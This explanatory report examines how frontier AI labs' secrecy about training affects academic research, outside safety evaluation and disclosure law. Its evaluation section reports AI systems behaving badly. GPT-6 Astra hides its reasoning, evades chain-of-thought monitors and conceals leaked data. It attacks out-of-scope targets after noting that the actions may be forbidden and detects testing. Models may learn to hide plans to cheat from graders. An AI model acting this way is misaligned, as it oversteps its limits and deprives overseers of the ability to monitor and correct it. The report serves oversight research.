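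Repeating an experiment can expose mistakes in the original. DeepMind's Chinchilla team corrected earlier advice on model size by redoing a published analysis. But academics who unknowingly repeat a lab's secret experiment can't compare their results with the lab's, so neither side learns of the other's mistakes.

Most academics don't try to train large models. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), 48.7% of papers on foundation models study how to run them, 36.1% study or adapt them after pre-training, and 13.3% study pre-training. The cost of pre-training could explain this even if the labs published everything.

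Academics who study pre-training usually work with small models and have to argue that their findings carry over to large ones. Such extrapolations can be badly wrong. For example, the fits in the Chinchilla paper give estimates of how much text a very large model needs that differ by more than a factor of three. Google probably has a better idea of which fit is right after training Gemini, but it hasn't published the token counts that would show this.

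Closed models can also be unsuitable for studying what models learn. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that many conclusions rest on assumptions that researchers can check only with open-weight models. A psychologist, for example, might want to know whether a model can learn to track other people's beliefs just by reading ordinary text. If a commercial chatbot passed her test, she would learn little, because its maker may have trained it on examples of the test. She would need a model with public training data, not just open weights.

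### The gap in money and staff

Much of the gap between university groups and frontier labs would remain without secrecy. Even with DeepSeek's published settings and a copy of its data, a university group with 64 chips of the same kind would need nearly five years to repeat the 2.7 million chip-hours of pre-training for DeepSeek's V3. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published first in *Nature* and then on *Schneier on Security*.

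The same companies can pay far more than universities. Heath's article puts the pay gap at more than ten to one, up from two or three to one a decade ago. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2025 study, based on nearly seven million papers, which estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. This suggests that universities are losing some of their most promising young researchers, although comparing two such different groups doesn't show how many left.

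Companies were hiring academics well before ChatGPT, on the understanding that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025). Unlike those earlier recruits, many academics who leave now stop contributing to the public literature. Secrecy therefore makes each departure more harmful to universities, even if it doesn't cause many of them.

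Secrecy could even have kept some researchers at universities, since they like to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that companies that allow publishing can hire researchers for about 20% less than those that forbid it. But a company that pays ten times a university salary can easily afford that difference. Secrecy may also draw researchers to the labs, because anyone who wants to know how frontier models work now has to join one.

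### The models academics use instead

Many academics have switched to models they can download. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in their research. He looked separately at papers that used only one family of models, such as GPT or Llama, because their authors had to choose:

| Share of single-family papers | 2023 | 2026 (to June) |
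|---|---|---|
| Used OpenAI's GPT models | 80.9% | 44.2% |
| Used any open-weight family | Not given for the same sample | 44.0% |

Of the papers that used several model families in 2026, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family. These figures are slightly imprecise, because a paper that used one of Alibaba's few closed Qwen models would count as open-weight.

Openness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the switch to open-weight models. Half of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single model family were Qwen, while Meta's Llama lost ground from 2025 to 2026. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that papers with authors at Chinese institutions chose a Chinese open-weight model 37.1% of the time, compared with 9.2% for papers with no apparent link to China. For other open-weight models, the shares were 15.0% and 18.5%. If researchers in China were choosing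 models for their openness, they should have chosen these other models more often too. Price, quality and performance in Chinese probably matter more.

Biomedicine has moved much less toward open-weight models. They made up only 12.2% of the uses that Wolfrath and colleagues counted in abstracts from 2022 onwards. Because it covers a longer period, that figure isn't directly comparable with Dunivin's for 2026. But a doctor testing a model on patient notes may also have less reason, and less equipment, to run it locally than a computer scientist does.

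Open weights have made some research much easier. DeepSeek's R1, for example, prompted a lot of university work on reinforcement learning. Academics still have strong models to study, but secrecy at OpenAI and Google has made them depend on a few companies that can stop releasing weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Most of those companies also keep their training data private.

### Attempts to rebuild open research

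Public computing programmes help with the cost of experiments. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource, a pilot the National Science Foundation launched in 2024, gives researchers time on government and donated computers. More people can run experiments as a result, but they still don't know what the labs have already found.

In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model with public weights, data and development process. Schneier and Sanders recommend it as an example for other countries. Researchers can use Apertus, like OLMo, to study how training data affects a model. But because it isn't meant to compete with frontier models, they can't use it to find out why the strongest models behave as they do.

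Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think universities should judge the quality of research and track where knowledge comes from, rather than try to compete at the frontier. That role would suit universities, but they can't trace the origins of an AI model's answers if its maker won't disclose the training data.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, started the Laude Institute in 2025 with $100 million of his own money to fund open research. In June 2026, according to The Information, he was urging academics to respond to the labs' secrecy by publishing more open research. By then the institute had given "Slingshot" grants to 15 research teams and was backing longer-term "Moonshot" labs. It will also give a new computing lab at Berkeley $3 million a year for five years, according to Maginative's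 *Databricks Co-founder Launches Laude Institute, Stakes His Own $100 Million*. Its board includes Jeff Dean, who in 2023 told Google's researchers to hold back their papers until the work was in products.

In 2025 the four big technology companies spent $100 million on AI about every two hours. Konwinski told Heath that, rather than trying to outspend them, he hopes open researchers can own the benchmarks that labs build their models to do well on. One Slingshot team has built a benchmark that Anthropic's chief executive mentioned when he launched Claude 4. Such benchmarks give open researchers some influence over what the labs work on, but the labs can use everything these researchers publish without having to publish anything in return.

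## What can outside safety evaluators not check when training details are hidden?

Outside evaluators can show that a model misbehaves simply by using it. When the model behaves well, they often can't tell whether the company fixed a problem or taught the model to hide it, because that depends on how the company trained it.

### What each kind of access adds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

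| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any prompt | Run test questions and try to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Use the probabilities to find better attacks |
| White-box | The weights and everything the network computes | Find stronger attacks, study the model's internals, train it further |
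| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, methods and the company's own test results | Trace problems to their source and test what the company didn't |

When they wrote, the outside audits that leading labs had publicly allowed were mostly black-box.

Black-box testing can't cover more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Suppose a model fails at a rate $p$ and an evaluator runs $n$ tests without seeing a failure. The evaluator can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below the value at which

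$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research in which Astra had to label data. In 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and Astra produced none. Its true rate of false labeling on that task is therefore probably below 0.015%, which could still mean up to 150 failures in a million similar tasks.

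Even that limit holds only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

An evaluator who has a model's weights can look for abilities that the company has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. By running such training, an evaluator can find out what someone who stole the model, or a customer allowed to fine-tune it, could make it do.

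White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. For example, an evaluator may worry that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the evaluator can only compare the model's answers to self-described liberals and conservatives. White-box access lets the evaluator train a simple classifier to guess a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, but this isn't proof, because the classifier might be too weak.

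A model's weights don't include a record of how the company trained it. DeepSeek has released V3's weights, for example, but nobody outside the company can search the model's training data. Searches of widely used public datasets have found child-abuse material that earlier checks missed. Knowing what the company has already tested would also let evaluators concentrate on what it hasn't.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, because such testing shows how the actual system behaves. A company could document its training perfectly and still produce a harmful model. That is a good reason to require black-box tests, but not to rely on them alone. Google went further in 2021 and told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and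 colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

### Did a grader see the chain of thought?

OpenAI did not train on a model's chain of thought because the model might learn to leave things out of it. This can happen if the grader that scores the model's attempts has access to the chain of thought and gives a lower reward when the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can then earn a higher reward either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and its chain of thought shows no plan to cheat in either case.

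Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats on 1% of tasks and mentions it in 90% of those cases. If a monitor reads the model's text and finds nothing suspicious, the chance that the model cheated falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If training has taught the model to mention cheating only 10% of the time, the same clean text lowers the chance only to about 0.9%, so reading it is almost useless. An outsider can't tell from the text which of these models they have, and can't learn from the weights what the grader saw during training.

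Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally let graders see chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account of its mistake. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic's error affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found its error by building a tool to search its past training runs, and no outsider could have done that search.

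OpenAI argued that the error did little damage. The grader's scores hardly changed when it could see the chain of thought, and the models' reasoning stayed about as easy to monitor throughout the affected training. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error had caused.

The reviewer still worried about a rare effect that OpenAI's measurements would miss. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, which were 1.5% of the total, and the grader marked it down only then, this would have happened in 0.0015% of all attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guessed it might have, about 150 million tokens would have taught the model to keep quiet about such goals.

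Whether that is enough to change the model depends on how large the run was. OpenAI withheld the size because it was commercially sensitive, and the reviewer called it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post. OpenAI did run experiments in which similar grading failed to change the chain of thought, and all but one used more affected samples than any released model had. But these experiments tested properties such as how confident the text sounded, not whether the grading stops a model from making rare admissions.

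Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed such admissions. It also said OpenAI's post was "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed that the company had chosen its evidence selectively. By withholding a figure from competitors, OpenAI also limited a safety review, even though it had shared a draft and answered most of the reviewer's questions.

### GPT-6 Astra

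When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It measured this with tests it had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each test, Astra does a task, then a second model reads its chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer.

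The g-mean² score combines the share of real cases a monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. If it is the product of the two, as its name suggests, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. For most lengths, monitors reading Astra's chain of thought scored lower than they did on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing at all.

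Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but this isn't always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them in a more obvious place.

Astra is also much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking at controlling what its chain of thought contains. When OpenAI asked models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When Astra was told to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly.

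Six months earlier, OpenAI had said it was encouraging that models were bad at controlling their own reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. A study published with GPT-5.4 Thinking found that one common kind of reinforcement learning made models more than ten times worse at it. Astra's control, however, increased during reinforcement learning. This suggests that OpenAI changed something important about its training, but the system card's training section has only a few general sentences about "diverse datasets" and reasoning.

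OpenAI wrote in the card that it was "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures" (CoT means chain of thought). It was also "quite confident" that changes to the architecture hadn't caused the increase in control. Readers can't check either claim because OpenAI published neither the grading code nor the training records.

The word "direct" also leaves out indirect effects on the model's reasoning. Redwood Research pointed out that rewarding a model only for its answers can still change how it reasons, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its habits. Either could make the reasoning less informative even if no grader saw it. The card also mentions changes to the pre-training data, which outsiders can't rule out as a cause.

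The press reported another possible cause. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026), The Information reported that OpenAI developed Astra partly with a technique that makes a model more capable but hides its reasoning. Mint reported that the technique is called "recurrent depth".

An ordinary Transformer runs each token through its layers once. A Transformer with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. If it has 60 layers and runs 40 of them four times, it does as much work per token as an ordinary network with 180 layers. The recurrent network does the extra work in numbers instead of words, so it can solve harder problems while writing down fewer steps.

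OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (quoted in TNW, 2026). Infobae noted that he didn't say what was wrong with the report or deny that Astra used greater depth. Anyone with a description of Astra's architecture could check whether it did. To find out whether the design made Astra harder to monitor, they would also need to compare models trained with and without that design, which only a lab could afford at Astra's scale.

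OpenAI later studied how its training had changed between GPT-5 and Astra. According to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia, it attributed the loss of transparency to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater capability. The system card had ruled out architecture only as a cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning, so the two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader of the card could easily have concluded that architecture played no part in the loss of transparency.

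The summary also gives a commercial reason for the change. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power to run. In some tests, according to the summary, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so this control alone doesn't show an intention to deceive.

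*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than the earlier Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI has released the data and code for many of its monitorability tests, so other labs can run them on their own models. Outsiders can run them on open-weight models, but they would need Astra's raw chain of thought to repeat them on Astra.

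### Models used only inside the company

If a company uses a model only internally, it may never publish a system card, and outsiders can't buy black-box access. Such a model may be able to do more damage than a public one, because it can work on the company's own code and training data.

The public learned of one such case only because OpenAI chose to describe it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access.

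Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions that companies should answer. It covers any model that does sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can also use it:

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model compares with public ones, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to it |
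| Usage | Its tasks, how long it works without human direction, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors it, and whether anyone has tried to get past the monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond, how far internal models differ from public ones, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that human experts review. This last item would have been useful in the cases of accidental grading, which were mistakes in the training process. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

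Disclosing some of this information could do harm. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might speed up their own. Companies might also avoid looking for problems that they would have to report. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reporting and high-level summaries can handle most of these risks, but they accept that nobody can easily verify a report without access to the models, so a company could understate the danger.

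### Can confidential access do the job?

The strongest argument against publication is that a company can safely show a trusted evaluator far more than it could tell everyone. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to arrange this access. Evaluators could run their tests through an interface that never gives them the weights, or work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts could bind them to secrecy, as they do financial auditors. Casper and colleagues think a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to leak know-how, because rival labs keep trying to hire those employees.

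Evaluators with confidential access have already found things that published training details wouldn't have revealed. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises before its release. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade internet access. Its raw chain of thought, which ChatGPT users see only in summary, showed that it often considered whether an action was allowed and then went ahead anyway. It also often considered whether the setting was simulated, which makes the result harder to interpret.

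After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said their work would have been much harder without chain-of-thought transcripts, according to Infobae.

But companies have given outside evaluators very different amounts of access:

| Evaluator | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
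| Apollo, testing Astra | Three days with a near-final version | Visible chain of thought for only two days, and none for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Redwood, reviewing the accidental grading | An early draft and answers from staff | No figure for the size of the training run |
| David Rein of METR, at Anthropic | Three weeks attacking its internal monitoring | Only some of the systems |
| METR, comparing companies | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company had to agree to take part |

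Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it couldn't compare how often Sol and Astra recognised that they were being tested. It had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. Charnock and colleagues say that Rein found several new weaknesses, and they count this as a benefit to Anthropic as well as the public.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This could solve Apollo's problem, since someone who works at a lab for months has time to learn how it trains its models. Whether it would solve Redwood's depends on the evaluators' access. To check whether a grader saw the chain of thought, they would need the grading code and the records of past training runs as well as the finished model.

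Evaluators also have a reason to avoid upsetting a lab that can choose them and end the arrangement whenever it likes. An outside body could appoint them for a fixed term, but a voluntary pledge doesn't create such a body.

Evaluators also need to be free to publish. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for breaking company policy by sharing sensitive information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three want to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns, and outsiders don't know enough to judge. But the case shows that the company decides which outsiders may learn what its staff know. An embedded evaluator who signed an ordinary employee's secrecy agreement would face the same restriction.

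A reasonable compromise would let the lab remove trade secrets from a report but not change its conclusions. Evaluators should also be able to publish what they asked for and didn't get. Redwood did this when it disclosed that OpenAI had withheld the size of the training run, so readers could see which of Redwood's conclusions depended on trusting OpenAI.

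## What must labs disclose by law, and what more is proposed?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require public summaries of training data and public documents about safety, but none requires a frontier lab to publish a model's architecture, parameter count or training compute. Of the three, only the EU gives a regulator the right to see most training details.

| Law | What the company publishes | What a regulator gets | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
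|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request | New models since August 2025, older ones from August 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | Nothing more | Since January 2026 | None named |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
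| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | From January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train their models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also request technical documentation, which is kept confidential. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the architecture, parameter count, training methods, main design choices, training compute, energy use, and the origin and selection of the data.

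The documentation covers nearly everything OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. But officials have to protect any trade secrets they receive, so university researchers learn nothing from it.

The Act has extra rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The unconfirmed figures for GPT-4 put it above that threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the threshold, so whether the presumption applies could depend on how much compute the rest of its training took. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models. A model's presence on the list suggests that its training compute exceeded the threshold, although the Commission can also add models for other reasons.

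Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires companies to report to the AI Office on each systemic-risk model, including how they use the model in their own development work. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, the Code doesn't specify which facts about internal use these reports should contain.

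The Code's signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 transparency index, mostly on questions about how people use the models. Wan and colleagues scored the companies before the AI Office could fine anyone, so the results are a poor test of the law.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, fine companies and request access to a model, including its source code. In principle, its experts could now check whether a grader saw a model's chain of thought during training, which outside evaluators have had to take on trust. But the Act doesn't require routine inspections of training runs, so they may not check.

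### What an EU training-data summary can tell a reader

Every company's public summary, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, must follow a template from the AI Office. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, across both pre-training and post-training. It also has a section on how the company respected copyright owners' wishes and removed illegal content.

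The template is vague about quantities. It has three size bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would both fall in the top band, although V4-Pro trained on more than twice as much text. Suppose a reader somehow knew that a model in that band used 50 billion parameters per token. The $6ND$ formula would then give

$$C > 6 \times (50 \times 10^{9}) \times (10 \times 10^{12}) = 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

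with no upper limit. In practice the reader wouldn't know the parameter count either.

The template is more useful for web pages. A large company has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each, so a newspaper can check whether a lab collected a lot of text from its site. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, though detailed, named Common Crawl but not the websites in it. The template's list helps novelists less because it names websites, not books, and a blogger whose site falls outside the top 10% can't tell whether the lab used it.

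For researchers, the most serious omission is each dataset's share of the training text, which the GPT-3 paper gave but summaries that follow the EU template can leave out. Readers also can't search the data for benchmark questions. The summaries were designed mainly to help copyright owners, and they are more useful for that purpose than for research.

### California's two laws

AB 2013 applies to far more companies than SB 53. Anyone who offers Californians a free or paid generative AI system released in 2022 or later must post a summary of its training data, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. The developer must also post one before each substantial modification.

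The summary must cover twelve topics, listed in the court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether the company bought or licensed the data, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data. Companies can give the number of data points as a "general range", so they can be almost as vague about size as in the EU.

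The law also defines "train" to include testing and validating a model, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. But a company can summarise its training and test data without disclosing whether any questions appear in both.

Under California's AB 2013, an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on her drawings might find a dataset to check and the dates when xAI collected it. But the law doesn't expressly require the searchable list of works she would need (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). According to Conventus Law, AB 2013 also names no penalty or enforcement agency and doesn't settle whether "a large corpus of internet text and images" would be an adequate description.

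SB 53 covers safety instead of data. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The highest estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about a third of that threshold.

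These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). This made a common practice compulsory. Twelve companies voluntarily published or updated such frameworks in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

SB 53 also requires a company to publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarize the company's risk assessments and explain the role of any outside evaluators. A delay like Google's with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card could now cost a company up to $1 million. OpenAI said it didn't publish a card for GPT-4.1 because it wasn't a frontier model. Under SB 53, whether it counted as one would depend partly on how much compute OpenAI had used to train it.

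Regulators learn somewhat more than the public. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, mostly as events that cause death or injury or sharply raise the risk of a catastrophe. Most of the six cases OpenAI published in September 2026 probably wouldn't qualify. Companies can also black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish if they explain why.

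### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit requirement starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety framework, which readers can't tell from the framework alone. Outsiders would learn how the company trained its models only if auditors examined the training and could publish their findings.

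### Which facts stay private

| Training detail | EU public summary | EU confidential documentation | AB 2013 | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameter count | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training compute | No | Yes | No | No |
| Energy use | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training methods | No | Yes | No | No |
| Data sources | Main ones | Yes | In general terms | No |
| Amount of data | Broad band | Yes | General range | No |
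| Share of each source | No | Not specifically | No | No |
| Train-test overlap | No | Not specifically | No | No |

A company that posted the required data summaries could comply with every law in the table and still publish a report with as little information about training as GPT-4's.

### xAI's lawsuit

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In January, xAI asked the court to block enforcement against the company while the case continued.

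xAI's main argument, in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), is that models differ largely because companies train them on different data, so a rival that learned xAI's sources would get the same data. A company building a legal model, for example, might gain an edge by using Justia, a free legal website, when others rely on the courts' own sites. xAI argues that consumers care about how well a model performs, and that only competitors could use the details of its data.

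The argument is stronger for some facts than others. Knowing about an unusual private source could help a rival, although Justia isn't a good example because anyone building a legal model would think of it. xAI also says rivals would learn the size of its datasets and how it cleans them. But the law accepts general ranges for size, and a company must disclose only whether it modified the data and why, so it wouldn't have to give its filtering rules.

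Trade secrets count as property, so xAI argues that forcing it to reveal them is a taking, for which the US Constitution requires the government to pay. It relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticide data. The case only partly helps xAI, because the Court found that disclosure would take Monsanto's property only if the company had submitted the data under an explicit promise of confidentiality. xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 after the governor had signed AB 2013, so it knew what the law would require. Its argument is stronger for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which came out before the signing.

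Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). To show that it had secrets to protect, xAI would have had to describe them in more detail, but courts can usually keep such evidence confidential by letting a company file it under seal.

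Other labs seem to have thought they could comply. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). xAI had also posted a limited disclosure as a precaution. If California accepts that disclosure, xAI will have complied without giving up any trade secrets, by its own account. The dispute therefore depends on how much detail the law requires, which no court has decided.

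### Compelled speech

xAI's other main argument is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. American courts apply different tests to such laws:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that target speech for its content or viewpoint | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly designed to serve it |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech in general | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
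| *Zauderer* | Required commercial statements that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable purpose, without an undue burden on the company |

xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It claimed that California was trying to influence what its models say by targeting the data behind them, and pointed to talk of "biases" in support of the law. The judge found that the language xAI quoted came from a labour federation and not from any legislator or the law itself. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people to choose between products, and applied *Central Hudson*.

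He wasn't persuaded that summaries would be useless to every consumer, since a buyer might want to know, for instance, whether a model had learned from medical data. But he thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, because further evidence might show that general summaries are of little use. The Volokh Conspiracy also quotes his reasons for rejecting xAI's claim that the law is too vague: the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list, and xAI used the word "dataset", which it called unclear, without difficulty in its own complaint.

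xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its July brief California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California, compared the summary to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply the easier *Zauderer* test. It argued that parents, artists, financial advisers and corporate buyers all have reasons to care what a model learned from.

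The comparison with a food label is a good answer to the trade-secret objection, since a label lists ingredients without revealing the recipe. It also shows how limited the law is, because a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does needs to know how it was made as well as what went into it.

The three judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They brought up recent decisions by their court upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI reported that the judges hadn't published a ruling by 28 November.

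A win for California might not help a law that required more technical disclosure. The judge treated the summaries required by AB 2013 as commercial speech because they could help customers choose a product. Very few customers would choose a chatbot by its learning rate or the design of its attention layers. A state that wanted those details published for the sake of science would need a different justification, and labs could much more easily defend them as trade secrets.

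### The security objection

Companies also object that disclosure could help attackers. AB 2013 exempts systems made only for security or for flying aircraft, and national security systems available only to the federal government. SB 53 lets companies redact sensitive passages. The objection applies more strongly to the EU's list of scraped domains, because attackers could use it to choose sites for data poisoning, although they could have guessed many of the largest sources without it.

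Confidential filing addresses most of the objection, but it creates a smaller risk that hackers will target the regulator, which would hold every lab's training details.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered several bills that go further than the state laws. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in December 2023 and influenced by the transparency index, would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers must disclose about their models. Possible disclosures include the sources and size of the training data and the compute used in training. This bill is the most likely to help researchers because much of this information would be public. How much it helped would depend on how much detail the commission required, and the commission could accept broad ranges like those in the EU's template.

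The TRAIN Act, proposed in 2024, would let copyright owners subpoena a company for the relevant records if they believe in good faith that it trained on their work. If the company refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work. This would help the illustrator far more than AB 2013 does, but what she learned wouldn't have to become public.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data, weights and training details on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would let the government learn more about frontier models than any current law does, but it might not give the public any more information.

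### What researchers have asked for

Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open about data and compute, and think governments should consider stepping in.

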